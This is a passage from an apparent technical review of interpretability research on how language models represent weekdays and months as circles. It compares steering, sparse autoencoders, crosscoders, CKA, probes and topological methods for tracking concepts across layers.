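Guérand and Nguyen acknowledge that a long bar can come from irrelevant structure in the activations. They also derive their directions only from clusters, and the same method would not suit a loop. The average of the points on a ring lies near its centre, and adding a single direction would move every weekday the same way instead of moving each one to the next.

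## Weekdays and months, the best-studied loops

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the weekday circle by moving activations from one weekday's position to another's. Most later work on weekday and month circles builds on these experiments.

### Finding the circles

Engels and colleagues searched for these loops without choosing weekdays in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. One direction cannot cover a circle, so the dictionary should contain several similar directions for it. They therefore grouped the directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting point clouds.

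They were looking for what they call irreducible features. No rotation can split the coordinates of such a feature into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude are roughly independent, so a map of places is reducible. The coordinates of a circle depend on each other, because a point at the far right cannot also be at the top.

In GPT-2, they scored 1,000 groups on these two criteria. The weekday group ranked 9th, twentieth-century years 15th and months 28th. They had already picked out these three by eye, so the ranking is more a check on the scores than a discovery of the circles. They also found circles of days and months in Mistral 7B.

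The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, because the first measured how strongly the group was active. Engels and colleagues say the whole cloud is best thought of as a cone. A cone that includes its tip has no hole, so if some activations are weak enough to lie near the tip, a barcode of the whole cloud may contain no loop even though the plot of two components shows a clear circle.

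### Moving a day around the circle

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". They paired every day with seven durations to make 49 weekday prompts, and every month with twelve durations to make 144 month prompts.

| Model | Weekdays correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
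| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has circles for both weekdays and months but did no better than guessing, so a model can arrange the weekdays in a circle without being able to count days.

For the other two models, Engels and colleagues reduced the activations at the day or month word to five principal components. They then fitted a linear map $P$ from these components to a plane in which each day or month has its proper angle on a circle. To change the day, they replaced the activation with

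$$x' = \bar x + W^{\top}P^{+}\big(u(\theta') - PW\bar x\big),$$

where $\bar x$ is the average activation over all prompts, $W$ keeps the five components, $P^{+}$ maps the plane back to them, and $u(\theta')$ is the point on the circle for the new day. (The published formula omits $PW$ before the second $\bar x$.) The new activation contains the chosen angle and, apart from that, only the average of all prompts.

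In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. The effect was clearest for weekdays. It faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day or month to the last token.

The fitted circle alone would be weak evidence. The average activations of seven days span at most six dimensions, so a map that can use five of them could produce a near-circle for almost any order of the days. But circles also appeared in the two leading components at many layers, without any fitting. And if the days were seven unrelated points, a single plane would contain only about a third of their differences, so changing only the position in that plane should work much less well than changing everything.

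Another experiment by Engels and colleagues suggests that the weekday circle keeps roughly the same directions at layers 6 and 8 of Mistral. They took the plane that the autoencoder had found at layer 8 and used it to intervene at layer 6. The intervention still worked, with an average score of −2.32, where lower values mean a stronger shift towards the new day. A circle fitted directly to the layer 8 activations failed at layer 6, scoring 0.03, although it had done better than the autoencoder's plane at layer 8 (−2.58 against −2.01). A fit to one layer's data can therefore miss the directions that the layers share.

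### Two bars in the calendar experiment

Gardinazzi and colleagues reused the month prompt, with the duration fixed at four months, for the twelve-prompt example in the first section. They joined each prompt to its two nearest neighbours and ran zigzag persistence on Mistral 7B. The main loop at the month word lasted from layer 5 to layer 14, and a loop at the last word before the answer lasted from layer 21 to layer 32.

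They present this as a toy example and report no comparison with random points. A comparison is needed because each prompt has at least two edges, and any finite graph whose points all have at least two edges contains a closed path. A layer therefore has a loop unless filled triangles cover all its closed paths. Accidental loops can also last for several layers, so a suitable control would put twelve unrelated words in the same sentence and record how long their longest loop lasts.

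Finding the months in calendar order around a loop would be much stronger evidence than finding a loop alone. Twelve points have 19,958,400 possible orders around a ring, so a complete ring in calendar order would almost certainly not be an accident. The plots by Engels and colleagues make such a ring likely for the month word in Mistral.

It is less clear whether the second loop continues the first. The two bars come from separate zigzags, one for each token position, so a single bar could not have spanned both loops. The copying at layers 15 to 17 falls between the two bars, which is consistent with the second loop continuing the first. However, the second loop, at the last word, could represent the month in the question, the month in the answer, or both. These can't be told apart because every prompt adds the same number of months. January, February and March lead to May, June and July,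 so prompts that are neighbours by month are also neighbours by answer. Persistent extension would not resolve this, because the same prompts would form the loop in the same order either way.

Varying the duration would help show whether the loop represents the starting month or the answer. "Four months from January" and "two months from March" start from different months but have the same answer, May. If their activations at the last word lie close together, the loop there represents the answer.

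### Adding in base 10

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) varied the durations in a study of Llama-3.1-8B. To answer "what month is six months after August?", the model appears to add 6 and 8 to get 14, and then convert 14 into February. They had expected that it might rotate around the circle of months.

They first searched each layer for a small set of directions that held a given quantity, such as the starting month. To test a candidate set, they copied the values along those directions from one prompt into another and checked whether the answer changed as expected. Just before the feed-forward network of layer 18, the last token held both the starting month and the duration, and copying could change either with over 95% success. Just after it, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while the output month became available.

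They then copied activations between month questions and ordinary sums. When a month question received activations from "6+8=", the model tended to answer February. When a sum received activations from "six months after August", the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. Activations from month questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, led to different numbers. Even when the model got the month question wrong, as with "twenty months after October", the copied activations led to the correct sum in 63% of cases.

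The sums lie on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's feed-forward network, perform most of this computation for months, weekdays, hours and plain addition. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%.

In the calendar experiment, where every duration is four, the sums run from 5 to 16. On a circle of period 10, January and November would share a position (5 and 15), and so would February and December (6 and 16). A loop at this stage would have ten positions, one for each last digit of the sum. A researcher who looked only at the barcode could mistake it for the loop of months.

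The layers at which these results occur suggest a sequence, although they come from different models:

| Layers | Token | What happens | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 14 | month word | a loop persists in the zigzag | Mistral 7B |
| 15 to 17 | last | the day or month arrives | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B |
| 18 | last | the model adds two numbers | Llama-3.1-8B |
| 21 to 32 | last | a loop persists in the zigzag | Mistral 7B |
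| 22 to 25 | last | a circle of answers becomes reliable | Llama-3.1-8B |

If Mistral works like Llama, its two bars represent separate loops for different concepts, the month in the question and the month in the answer, with a number in between. But Feucht and colleagues warn against assuming that their mechanism exists in other models.

The circle may persist beyond layer 14, where the first bar ends, because one changed neighbour can end the bar of such a thin ring. In Llama, Feucht and colleagues recovered the circle at the input word across the layers, including layers well after the model had passed the information on.

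Their result is compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues. Moving a month around the early circle changes which number the model later adds, so the answer changes even if the addition doesn't take place on the circle. The search for a circle at layer 18 covered only five principal components, so it could have missed a weak one. Feucht and colleagues also had to make the number circles ten times their normal size to steer the answers with them. The exchanges between month questions and sums are harder to explain without a shared representation of numbers.

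### Steering along the fitted curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied the circle of answers near the end of the model. At layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, they averaged the activations of all prompts with the same answer and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They drew a second curve through the model's average output probabilities for the seven days. These also form a ring, because the model gives most of its probability to the right day and most of the rest to that day's neighbours.

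The correlation between distances along the two curves was 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. The weekday figure is less impressive than it looks, because all 21 pairs of days are one, two or three steps apart around the week. If two curves pass through the days in the same order at roughly even intervals, the distances along them will be nearly proportional whatever else is true of the model.

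The steering experiment is better evidence. To move an answer from one day to another, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the activation with 50 successive points, either along the curve or along the straight line between the two days. Along the curve, the most likely answer moved through the days in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-neighbouring days, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day.

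They measured how far the outputs strayed from the curve of normal outputs. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 when steering along the activation curve and 0.93 when steering along a straight line. For months, the totals were 0.36 and 1.09, respectively. They also searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the normal output curve. For weekdays, the resulting path was closer to the activation curve ($R^2$ = 0.77) than a straight line was ($R^2$ = 0.42).

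So the ring is a better guide for steering than a straight line. But the data consist of seven averages, and the researchers filled the gaps between them with a curve. A smooth change in the output halfway between Monday and Tuesday could mean that the model has a meaningful state there, but it could also come from mixing two separate states, particularly at layer 28 of 32, where little computation remains before the output.

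### Seven states

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (*Spokes, Not a Ring*, 2026) tested whether the points between the days have any meaning in the model. They steered along the same kind of curve, but did so at layer 2, at the weekday word, so that most of the model could still process the result. Their main prompts were neutral sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train".

As steering moved in equal steps around the curve, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Steering at layer 28 produced a smoother change, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found. The two layers also differed in this way on the arithmetic prompts that Wurgaft and colleagues had used.

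To measure this locally, Gupta and colleagues computed how strongly the activation at layer 28 responds to a tiny change at layer 2. They chose this measure because earlier work had found that ordinary activations often lie in regions where small changes have little effect. The response had seven minima, one at each day, which extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel.

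The size of the effect depends on the direction of the change. For changes along the curve, Llama-3.1-8B was 3.71 times as sensitive at points between the days as at the days themselves, and Mistral 7B was 6.68 times as sensitive. Averaged over all directions, the ratios were only 1.12 and 1.30. GPT-2 XL had hardly any spokes, with ratios of 1.34 along the curve and 1.01 averaged over all directions.

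The seven separate words for the days in a model's vocabulary strengthen the staircase but do not fully explain it. When Gupta and colleagues removed the 14 tokens for weekday names from the output before measuring its changes, the signal became much weaker, but the seven peaks remained. The peaks also appeared in random sets of other tokens.

### Looking for something between the days

Some inputs could still fall between the days despite the low sensitivity at the days themselves, so Gupta and colleagues looked for such inputs. Time of day is the obvious candidate. Engels and colleagues had found that, at layer 30 of Mistral, "very early" moved a day's activation towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next. They took this as a sign that the circle might represent continuous time, although they noted that the days otherwise cluster at the corners of a heptagon with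 nothing in between.

Gupta and colleagues used sentences that give a clock time and a day. The clock times shifted the day's position on the circle in the expected directions, but by at most 6.30 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the circle represented continuous time, midnight would lie halfway between two days, more than 20 degrees from either. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of about the same size.

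Most of the information about the hour lay in a direction almost perpendicular to the weekday plane. A test of which direction the model uses measured the predicted hour for sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along the perpendicular direction made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on which way the activation moved.

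Sentences can also express uncertainty between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." When the days were far enough apart to separate, the activations stayed near one of the two spokes rather than falling between them. As the sentence became more evenly balanced, the activations moved towards the centre of the circle, ending up 21 to 27% closer to it than those for a definite day. Averaging both groups together would have given a point between the days, where few individual activations lay.

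Finally, Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 short excerpts from web pages, each ending in a weekday. At first the activations were so scattered that some lay between the days. Their typical distance from their day's average was 0.65 times the radius of the ring, compared with 0.90 between neighbouring days. To find out why, the researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the seven days in turn and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23 and the points formed seven clusters, because the preceding text had mostly moved the whole ring without turning it.

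This also suggests subtracting each context's average over the seven days before computing a barcode. Without that step, a barcode computed from mixed natural sentences may show no hole, because shifts between contexts blur the ring. The subtraction removes most of that blur.

Gupta and colleagues claim that the arcs between the days do not correspond to meaningful intermediate values, not that the circular arrangement is spurious. They caution that the higher sensitivity between days might depend on how they drew the curve. Researchers do not yet know what causes regions of low sensitivity, or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies normal activations. The seven weekdays are also separate values, which makes discrete states especially likely, and Gupta and colleagues did not test a continuous concept such as colour.

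### What the birth scale can tell

Seven clusters around a circle and a continuous ring can both give one long bar in dimension 1, but the bars begin at different scales. A loop appears when the widest gap around it closes, so its birth scale measures that gap.

The gaps in a continuous ring shrink as more prompts are added. If 70 prompts have random positions on a circle of radius 1, the widest gap is on average about 0.43. With 700 prompts it is 0.064, and with 7,000 it is 0.0085. The birth scale therefore falls towards zero. If the prompts instead form seven tight clusters, additional prompts land inside the existing clusters, so the gaps between clusters remain. If every prompt lies within 0.1 of one of the seven points of the idealised week, the birth scale stays above 0.66 by the stability theorem, however many prompts there are.

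The clusters also produce six long bars in dimension 0, which end when the gaps between clusters close. A densely sampled ring has no such bars.

Real clusters lack sharp edges, which complicates the test. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted the context averages, activations were typically 0.23 from their cluster's centre, and neighbouring centres were 0.90 apart. If the scatter is normally distributed and equal in all directions of the plane, about 0.3% of a day's activations lie beyond the midpoint towards a given neighbour. With the 32,799 excerpts they kept for analysis, that is about 90 activations for each weekday. These could bridge the gap between clusters and lower the birth scale, even though there are seven clusters.

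Removing points in sparse regions makes the test more robust. With the same scatter, keeping only the densest half of the activations leaves clusters with a radius of about 0.19, separated by gaps about 0.5 wide, and adding prompts no longer closes these gaps. In an evenly populated ring, the densest half still covers the whole circle, so the birth scale keeps falling as prompts are added. However, a continuous ring with most of its points near the days would still look like seven clusters. This is because the test measures where the activations are, which depends on how often the prompts require a position between days.

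More prompts of the same kind are therefore not enough, because even a model with a continuous ring may place all sentences that simply name a day at seven points. The sample also has to include inputs that should fall between the days, as the clock times do. In the weekday plane, the widest gap of about 60 degrees corresponds to a birth scale of 1.00 on a circle of radius 1. Shifts of 6.30 degrees from both sides would reduce the birth scale to about 0.80, so on this measure the clock times leave most of the gap open.

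An empty arc means only that the chosen prompts did not produce activations there. Testing whether the model would process such an activation as an intermediate value requires steering.

### Circles from word statistics

Patterns in the training text could produce the arrangement of the days even if the model hasn't learnt to count them. On this point, Wurgaft et al. and Gupta et al. both cite *Symmetries in Language Statistics Shape the Geometry of Model Representations* by Karkada, Korchinski et al. (2026) and *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* by Prieto, Stevinson et al. (2026). According to Wurgaft et al., these papers show that the training text reflects how similar the days are to one another, and that this similarity shapes the model's activations.

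A small calculation shows how similarity can produce a circle. Suppose that the similarity between two weekdays depends only on how many steps apart they are, with values $s_0 = 1$, $s_1 = 0.5$, $s_2 = 0.2$ and $s_3 = 0.1$. If each day's vector has these inner products with the others, the seven-by-seven table of similarities has the eigenvalues

$$\lambda_m = s_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{3} s_k \cos\frac{2\pi k m}{7}.$$

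The eigenvalue for $m = 0$ corresponds to the average of all the days, which PCA removes. The others come in equal pairs, each corresponding to a plane in which the day numbered $j$ has the angle $2\pi jm/7$. Here $\lambda_1 = 1.35$, $\lambda_2 = 0.54$ and $\lambda_3 = 0.30$. The first two principal components therefore place the days on a perfect circle in calendar order and account for about 62% of the variance. The calculation uses only the similarities, so word statistics alone could explain why GPT-2 has the circles even though it cannot do the arithmetic.

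The barcode of the same seven vectors shows the loop less clearly than the PCA plot does. The distances between days one, two and three steps apart are 1.00, 1.26 and 1.34, so the loop closes at only 1.34 times the scale at which it appears, compared with 2.25 for the idealised week. The remaining 38% of the variance, which lies in other planes, makes the distances more alike. In a larger cloud with the same typical loop size as the earlier example ($G = 0.05$), Bobrowski and Skraba's test would give this loop a p-value of about 0.04. That would be significant if it were the only loop tested, but not after correction for even one other.

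## Probes, dictionaries and similarity measures as alternatives

Besides PCA plots, several other methods can track a concept across layers without computing holes. They differ in the data they require and in what counts as the same concept at layers 10 and 20.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small model that predicts a label from an activation $x$. For a yes/no label, it computes $w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ is a direction and $b$ a number, and predicts yes if the result is positive. The researcher fits $w$ and $b$ on labelled activations from one layer and measures accuracy on new ones. Repeating this at every layer shows where the probe is most accurate. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), for example, uses probe scores to choose which layers to study further.

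Probes use labels to identify a concept across layers. If one probe predicts the weekday at layer 10 and a newly fitted one predicts it at layer 20, both layers contain information about the weekday, even if the two probes use unrelated directions. Because probes rely on labels rather than shape, they also work for concepts that form no loop, such as yes/no properties and ordered scales.

But probes can be highly accurate for many different arrangements. In both the idealised week and the reordered week, a straight line can separate any day from the other six, so newly fitted probes would score perfectly at both layers. Using the layer 10 probes at layer 11 would reveal the change, but those probes would also fail if the ring had only rotated.

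Results also depend on the kind of probe. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, tested methods that remove a concept from a model's activations. One of these, LEACE, is designed to leave nothing that a linear probe can use. On a collection of short biographies, a small nonlinear network scored 99 at recovering the concept before removal and 98 after it, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A researcher using only linear probes would have concluded that the concept was gone.

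### Matching features between layers

Probes require a list of concepts in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary from unlabelled text. Written out, its approximation of an activation is

$$x \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i,$$

where each direction $d_i$, with its strength $z_i$, is a dictionary feature. A feature is active when its strength is above zero. Researchers name a feature afterwards by looking at the words that activate it most.

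Each layer has its own dictionary, so feature 500 at layer 10 has no particular relation to feature 500 at layer 11. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) describes two ways to link features across layers. The first finds the reordering of one dictionary's features that best matches the other's. The second multiplies the directions that features write at the earlier layer by the directions that features read at the later layer, which estimates how strongly each earlier feature would activate each later one.

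Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, argue that comparing the directions $d_i$ works well only for consecutive layers, because activations in distant layers have different distributions. They instead compare the contexts in which features are active. For each feature, they take the tokens that activate it most and look up those tokens' activations in a single shared layer, which gives a weighted set of points. The Wasserstein distance between two such sets measures how far apart the features are. They report better matches than direction-based methods for both neighbouring and distant layers.

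Like persistent extension, this method relies on the identity of the inputs, so rotation between layers doesn't affect it. But it could confuse features that are active on the same tokens for different reasons. For example, a feature for the word "Monday" and one for the start of the working week would share many tokens.

*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) proposes linking features across layers during training. The method trains each layer's features to predict those of the next layer, starting from the model's output and working backwards.

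### Dictionaries and curved concepts

Matching is harder for a circle, which needs several features. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They found that each feature covered part of a concept and many overlapping features were needed to cover the whole, although a few features could in principle span the plane of a circle and be active together at every point on it. For weekdays, individual features were selective for individual days. For years, some features responded to the last digit and others to the decade.

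To follow the weekday circle, a researcher therefore has to find the whole group of features at each layer. Bhalla and colleagues did this by modelling which features are active together:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big),$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and −1 otherwise. The numbers $h_i$ account for how often each feature is active, and $J_{ij}$ for the direct link between two features. Features for Monday and Tuesday are rarely active on the same token, so their $J_{ij}$ can be strongly negative. Strong links of either sign can thus indicate a shared concept.

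In a test with three features each for colours, days and temperature, these links separated the three concepts clearly, while cosine similarity between directions did not. Cosine similarity can work, since Engels and colleagues used it to find the weekday circles in GPT-2 and Mistral, but the newer result suggests that a search based on it will miss some concepts.

Two groups of day features can match perfectly even if the order of the week differs between their layers. If layer 11 reorders the ring, its Monday feature still matches the Monday feature in the other layer. To detect this, the researcher would also have to compare the directions of the seven features within each layer.

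### One dictionary for several layers

Crosscoders avoid matching by learning one dictionary for several layers at once. A crosscoder reads the activations $x_\ell$ of one token at all these layers and reconstructs each of them from the same strengths:

$$z = S\Big(\operatorname{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell E_\ell^{\top} x_\ell + b\Big)\Big), \qquad \hat x_\ell = D_\ell z + b_\ell.$$

Here ReLU sets negative values to zero and $S$ keeps only the largest values. Feature $i$ has a separate direction in each layer, the $i$th column of $D_\ell$, but all layers share its strength $z_i$, so the index $i$ identifies the concept across layers. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) explains that separate SAEs cannot show which concepts two layers share. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) states that training one SAE for every layer takes a lot of compute and often produces redundant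 features.

Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, found that standard crosscoders combine layers much less than they seem to. They set one layer's input to zero at a time and measured the relative change $S_i^\ell$ in each feature's strength. From this they computed

$$c_i = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^\ell}{\max_\ell S_i^\ell},$$

which runs from 1, if the feature depends on one layer, to the number of layers, if it depends on all of them equally. Changes of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 in four layers, with none in the others, would give a value of 2. With eight layers of Pythia 410M, the average was about 2. The same ratio computed from the lengths of the feature's directions was above 7, so a researcher who checked only the lengths would have thought the features were spread across nearly all eight layers.

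The concept may exist in more than two layers even when the value is 2. The residual stream carries much of the same information from layer to layer, so the crosscoder can read a concept from one layer and still reconstruct it correctly in the others. But features that depended on one layer tended to be less interesting, such as detectors for digits or closing brackets. Features with high values responded to groups such as US states and cities or words for negative emotions.

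Demou and colleagues' version, the fmxcoder, builds the weights for all layers from a smaller set of shared components. In some runs, they hid each layer's activations with a probability of 5% during training, which forces features to draw on several layers. They tested how well the best single feature could classify texts, using F1 scores averaged over six tasks. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found.

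| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | fmxcoder, nothing hidden | fmxcoder, 5% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia 410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Standard crosscoders did worse than separate SAEs in three of the four models. The fmxcoders did better than both in all four, but the version with the best scores is not the best for tracking concepts across layers. In Pythia 410M, its features still depended on about two layers. That number doubled only when some layers were hidden during training, which lowered the F1 score. Each result comes from one training run, and the eight layers studied are all near the middle of the model.

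A crosscoder might be a good way to track the weekday circle. If it learned a feature for each day, the seven directions at each layer would show how the days were arranged there, with no need to match features across layers. Demou and colleagues did not test this.

### Comparing whole clouds

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) gives one number for how similar two clouds are. It needs the activations of the same inputs at two layers but no labels. After subtracting each layer's average, let $A_{ij}$ be the inner product of the activations of inputs $i$ and $j$ at one layer, and $B_{ij}$ the same quantity at the other. The linear version measures how well these two tables of inner products agree:

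$$\operatorname{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij} B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} B_{ij}^2}}.$$

The result is 1 if the clouds differ only by a shift, a rotation or a uniform change of size.

CKA compares arrangements point by point, so it detects the reordered week, unlike a comparison of barcodes. The CKA between the calendar ring and the reordered ring is exactly 0. If layer 11 places the seven days at equal steps along a straight line, its CKA with the calendar ring is 0.47. A reader can tell from this value that the arrangement has changed, but not that a loop has opened.

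CKA also compares whole clouds of activations, so a change to a single concept may barely affect it. Suppose the weekday ring makes up 1% of the variance in a large cloud, and the other 99% is spread evenly over ten directions unrelated to the weekday. If the next layer reorders the days and changes nothing else, the CKA is 0.9995. To detect the change, the researcher would have to average the activations for each day first, which requires labels.

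Pont and Garth found a similar problem when they used CKA to compare activations before and after removing a concept. One of their tasks was to classify pictures of birds as waterbirds or landbirds, where the background is an unwanted clue. After four of the removal methods, the activations were still similar overall, with a CKA of 85 to 86%, but they had lost much of the information needed for the task, and accuracy on the worst-performing group of pictures fell from 57% to between 14% and 28%.

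Intrinsic dimension is an even coarser measure. It is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the cloud, which is one for a curve and two for a sheet, however many numbers each activation contains. One common estimate uses the ratio $\mu_i$ of each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour to its distance to its nearest. If the points are spread evenly over a shape of dimension $D$, the ratio exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-D}$, which gives the estimate

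$$\hat D = \frac{N}{\sum_i \ln \mu_i}.$$

The estimate fails for the idealised week. Each day has two neighbours at the same distance, so every ratio is 1, the sum is zero and $\hat D$ is infinite. With enough points, a ring and a straight timeline both have dimension 1, so the measure doesn't distinguish them. It can show that a point cloud becomes simpler or more complex with depth, but it doesn't identify a concept at any layer.

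### Peaks for concepts and saddles for interference

Pont and Garth also combine probes with persistent homology, in a method they call Topological Concept Representations. It starts from concepts that already have labels, or that another method has discovered. Each concept $i$ gets a score $m_i$, which is the amount by which a probe improves on the best constant guess. Each pair gets an interference score based on what happens to one concept when LEACE removes the other:

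$$r_{i \to j} = 1 - \frac{m_j \text{ after removing } i}{m_j}.$$

Combining the two directions, for example by averaging them, gives a number $\rho_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. Multiplying it by the lower of the two concept scores gives $s_{ij} = \min(m_i, m_j)\,\rho_{ij}$.

Suppose that in the bird pictures the background has a score of 0.6 and the bird type 0.4. Removing the background lowers the bird type's score to 0.2, so $r = 0.5$. Removing the bird type lowers the background's score to 0.45, so $r = 0.25$. The average of the two $r$ values is 0.375, so $s = 0.4 \times 0.375 = 0.15$.

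The two concepts are peaks with heights 0.6 and 0.4, joined by a saddle at height 0.15. As a threshold falls, a component appears for the background at 0.6 and another for the bird at 0.4. The two merge at 0.15, and the bird's component ends because its peak is lower. The persistence diagram therefore has a point for the bird with birth 0.4 and death 0.15. The difference, 0.25, measures how far the bird can be read independently of the background. The background's component never merges into one with a higher peak, so it lasts down to a fixed lowest level.

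Twenty concepts form 190 pairs, but the diagram keeps only the 19 saddles at which groups merge. To edit the representation, a researcher changes the diagram and uses an optimiser to adjust the activations until they produce the new diagram. Lowering a peak removes a concept, and lowering a saddle separates two concepts.

Each point of the graph underlying this diagram is a concept rather than a prompt, and the filtration follows probe scores rather than distances, so the diagram's components are not holes in the activation cloud. Stretching the idealised week tenfold in one direction breaks the long loop in its barcode into two loops, each of which closes at a scale only 2% above its birth. The probe-based diagram does not change in the version of the method based on squared error, because a linear probe can undo the stretch.

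In the removal experiments, Pont and Garth lowered the saddle between the unwanted concept and the task before applying each of seven existing methods. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose by an average of 21.89 percentage points across four data sets, at similar levels of linear leakage (how well linear probes could still predict the unwanted concept). Much of this came from the bird pictures, where the average gain was 53.91 points, while the gain on two of the text collections was about 6 points. Nonlinear probes could often still recover the concept about as well as without the extra step, so the step helped preserve the task rather than remove the concept completely.

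They also trained two small image classifiers to reproduce the concept diagram of a larger one. In one, linear probes could recover more of the variance in 20 concepts after this training. The share rose to 60.05%, 5.54 points above the best competing method. In the other, a competing method did slightly better.

All these experiments used a single layer near the end of a model, and Pont and Garth leave multiple layers to future work. Computing a diagram for each layer would not require matching concepts between layers, because each concept has the same name in every layer. But seven concepts, one for each day of the week ("is Monday", "is Tuesday" and so on), would give seven peaks and six merges. The merges form a tree, which cannot record that the days are arranged in a ring.

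### Mapper graphs of features

Mapper, another method from topological data analysis, can graph the features of a dictionary. It sorts a set of points into overlapping groups, draws a node for each group and joins two nodes if their groups share a point. *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* shows such a graph for SAE features of GPT-2 small. Along one path, the features move from phrases such as "attributed to" through "connect" and "belong" to "in conjunction with". The essay leaves comparing layers as a next step.

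Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, used Ball Mapper to draw a graph for each of 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. Each node in these graphs is a group of points within a fixed distance of a chosen centre. They started with lists of named concepts, such as foods and animals, and selected features whose automatically written descriptions resembled those names. Features for food and electronic devices were mixed in early layers and more clearly separated in deeper ones. One node on the border between food and animals contained "sugar", "honey" and "bee".

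The concept's name in the feature descriptions links the layers, so a wrong description can break the link or create a false one. Yan and colleagues compare the graphs by eye and do not match nodes or loops between them.

The shape of the graph also depends on how the points are grouped. With a radius of 0.9, three balls can cover the idealised week: Saturday to Monday, Monday to Wednesday, and Wednesday to Friday. Neighbouring balls share Monday and Wednesday, but no ball contains both Friday and Saturday, so the graph is a path with no loop, even though the points form a perfect ring. The same method can recover the ring when there are many points around the circle, but a dictionary may have only a few features for each day.

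### Labels, cost and coverage

| Method | Labels needed | Main cost | Concepts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | for every concept | labelling; one small fit per concept and layer | any listed concept that is linearly readable |
| SAEs with matching | only to name features | training a dictionary for each layer | many, but curved ones split into pieces |
| Crosscoders | only to name features | 12 to 42 hours on one GPU for eight layers, for fmxcoders | many, if features span the layers |
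| CKA | none | a few matrix products per pair of layers | none individually |
| Intrinsic dimension | none | finding nearest neighbours | none individually |
| Topological Concept Representations | for every concept, unless discovered | a removal and a new probe for each ordered pair, in the interference version | listed concepts and how they merge |
| Mapper on features | names to select or interpret features | training the dictionaries | groups of related features |
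| Homology of activations | only to name holes | neighbour graphs and barcodes; more for matching loops | clusters, loops and cavities |

Gardinazzi and colleagues compared homology with simpler measurements for pruning layers, Malhotra and colleagues for tracking fine-tuning, and Fay and colleagues for detecting attacks. None of them tested whether homology tracks a named concept from layer to layer better than a probe or a dictionary.

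Researchers could compare the methods directly by planting a ring in real activations, then rotating it, reordering it or opening it into an arc in later layers, so that the correct answer is known. Every method would receive the same prompts. The comparison should include a simple baseline, the table of distances between the average activations for the seven days of the week, which shows both the order of the days and whether the ring closes. Homology may add little to this table when the prompts are labelled and there are only seven values. It can add more when nobody knows which prompts form the loop, so a fair test would also include runs without labels.
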